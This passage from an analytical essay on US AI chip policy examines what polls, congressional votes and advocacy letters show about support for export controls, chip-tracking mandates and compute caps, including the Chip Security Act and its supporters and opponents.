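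On another question in the same survey, 64% of respondents said American policy on the chip trade should give priority to preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI, and 24% chose letting American companies sell their technology abroad. Support for the strict limit was seven points lower than for the general aim, and opposition was twelve points higher. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ in form, but some people seem to accept the purpose of export controls and still reject a strict version of them.

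In a speech at the Reagan forum that December, Senator Banks conflated the two, citing the survey as showing that over 60% of Americans didn't want the highest-end chips to go to China. That figure came from the question about priorities. A smaller majority backed the strict limit.

Polls on domestic AI policy have asked about goals and agencies more than about compute. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a July 2026 survey found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a test designed by the government. Such a test could apply to all developers or only to those above a compute or spending threshold, so the survey doesn't show support for a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

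In a Politico poll that September, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. But they were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries, as Goddard (2026) reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead. Someone with that priority might support export controls, which slow rival countries, but oppose a cap, which would slow everyone.

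None of these published results compares support for all five instruments and a cap among the same people, and separate polls can't show how much the supporters of different policies overlap. If, for example, 57% of people support strict chip limits and 60% support a reporting duty, the share who support both could be anywhere from 17% (57 + 60 − 100) to 57%. The two policies could therefore have largely separate supporters, or everyone who supports chip limits could also support reporting.

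In 2023, researchers at GovAI surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, one at a time. Most respondents agreed with nearly all of them. But these were practices for AI companies to adopt, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the researchers didn't ask which rules governments should make about chips.

### Votes and letters

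Votes on a standalone bill are better evidence of substantive agreement than polls, because legislators are voting on a specific text. The clearest examples are the House vote for the Remote Access Security Act and the unanimous committee vote for the Chip Security Act. A vote for this year's defence bill will be much weaker evidence. Members who dislike all three chip measures may vote for it to fund the armed forces, and supporters of the measures may vote against it for unrelated reasons. In July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, according to an article from Sen. Jim Banks's office.

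The bargaining over the AI Overwatch Act is also a sign that its supporters agree on more than a slogan, because they were negotiating how long a specific ban should last. Banks and Warren led a group of senators who wanted the chip bills in the defence package, and the version that went in shortened the proposed ban on selling Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months.

The Chip Security Act has the most varied supporters: Heritage Action, FDD Action, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Their arguments for it are less varied. In its endorsement, the fund cites Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs but doesn't mention AI escaping human control. The letter ARI published focuses just as much on China. Both documents were meant to persuade Congress, so the groups may have picked the reasons most likely to work there. Each group's other campaigns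 are a better guide to its aims.

The bill's opponents have a coalition too. In a letter to the committee, CCIA and other industry associations asked lawmakers to have technical experts from government and the chip industry evaluate tracking methods before requiring any. Huizenga's June 2026 version begins with a study, but ITI still opposed the bill in September, which suggests that its members objected to more than requiring tracking before studying it. ITI's stated reason was that all three bills would "undermine the American tech stack", meaning the chips, software and services that American companies sell together.

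The Chip Security Act's supporters could still disagree about the method, which the bill leaves to the Commerce Department. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have let companies based in the United States certify that they kept secure control of their own chips. That would be convenient for a large cloud provider, and perhaps reasonable, since such companies have a lot to lose by lying, but it would not require anyone outside the company to check.

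Some people who want the bill to work think it is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, objects that the committee's text allows "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for, and gives the Commerce Department a year to require any mechanism at all. The point about inspections is sound, because a smuggler who knows the date can borrow chips for the day. If Commerce settled for scheduled audits and signed statements, the law would do little of what either of two supporters, Heritage Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wanted.
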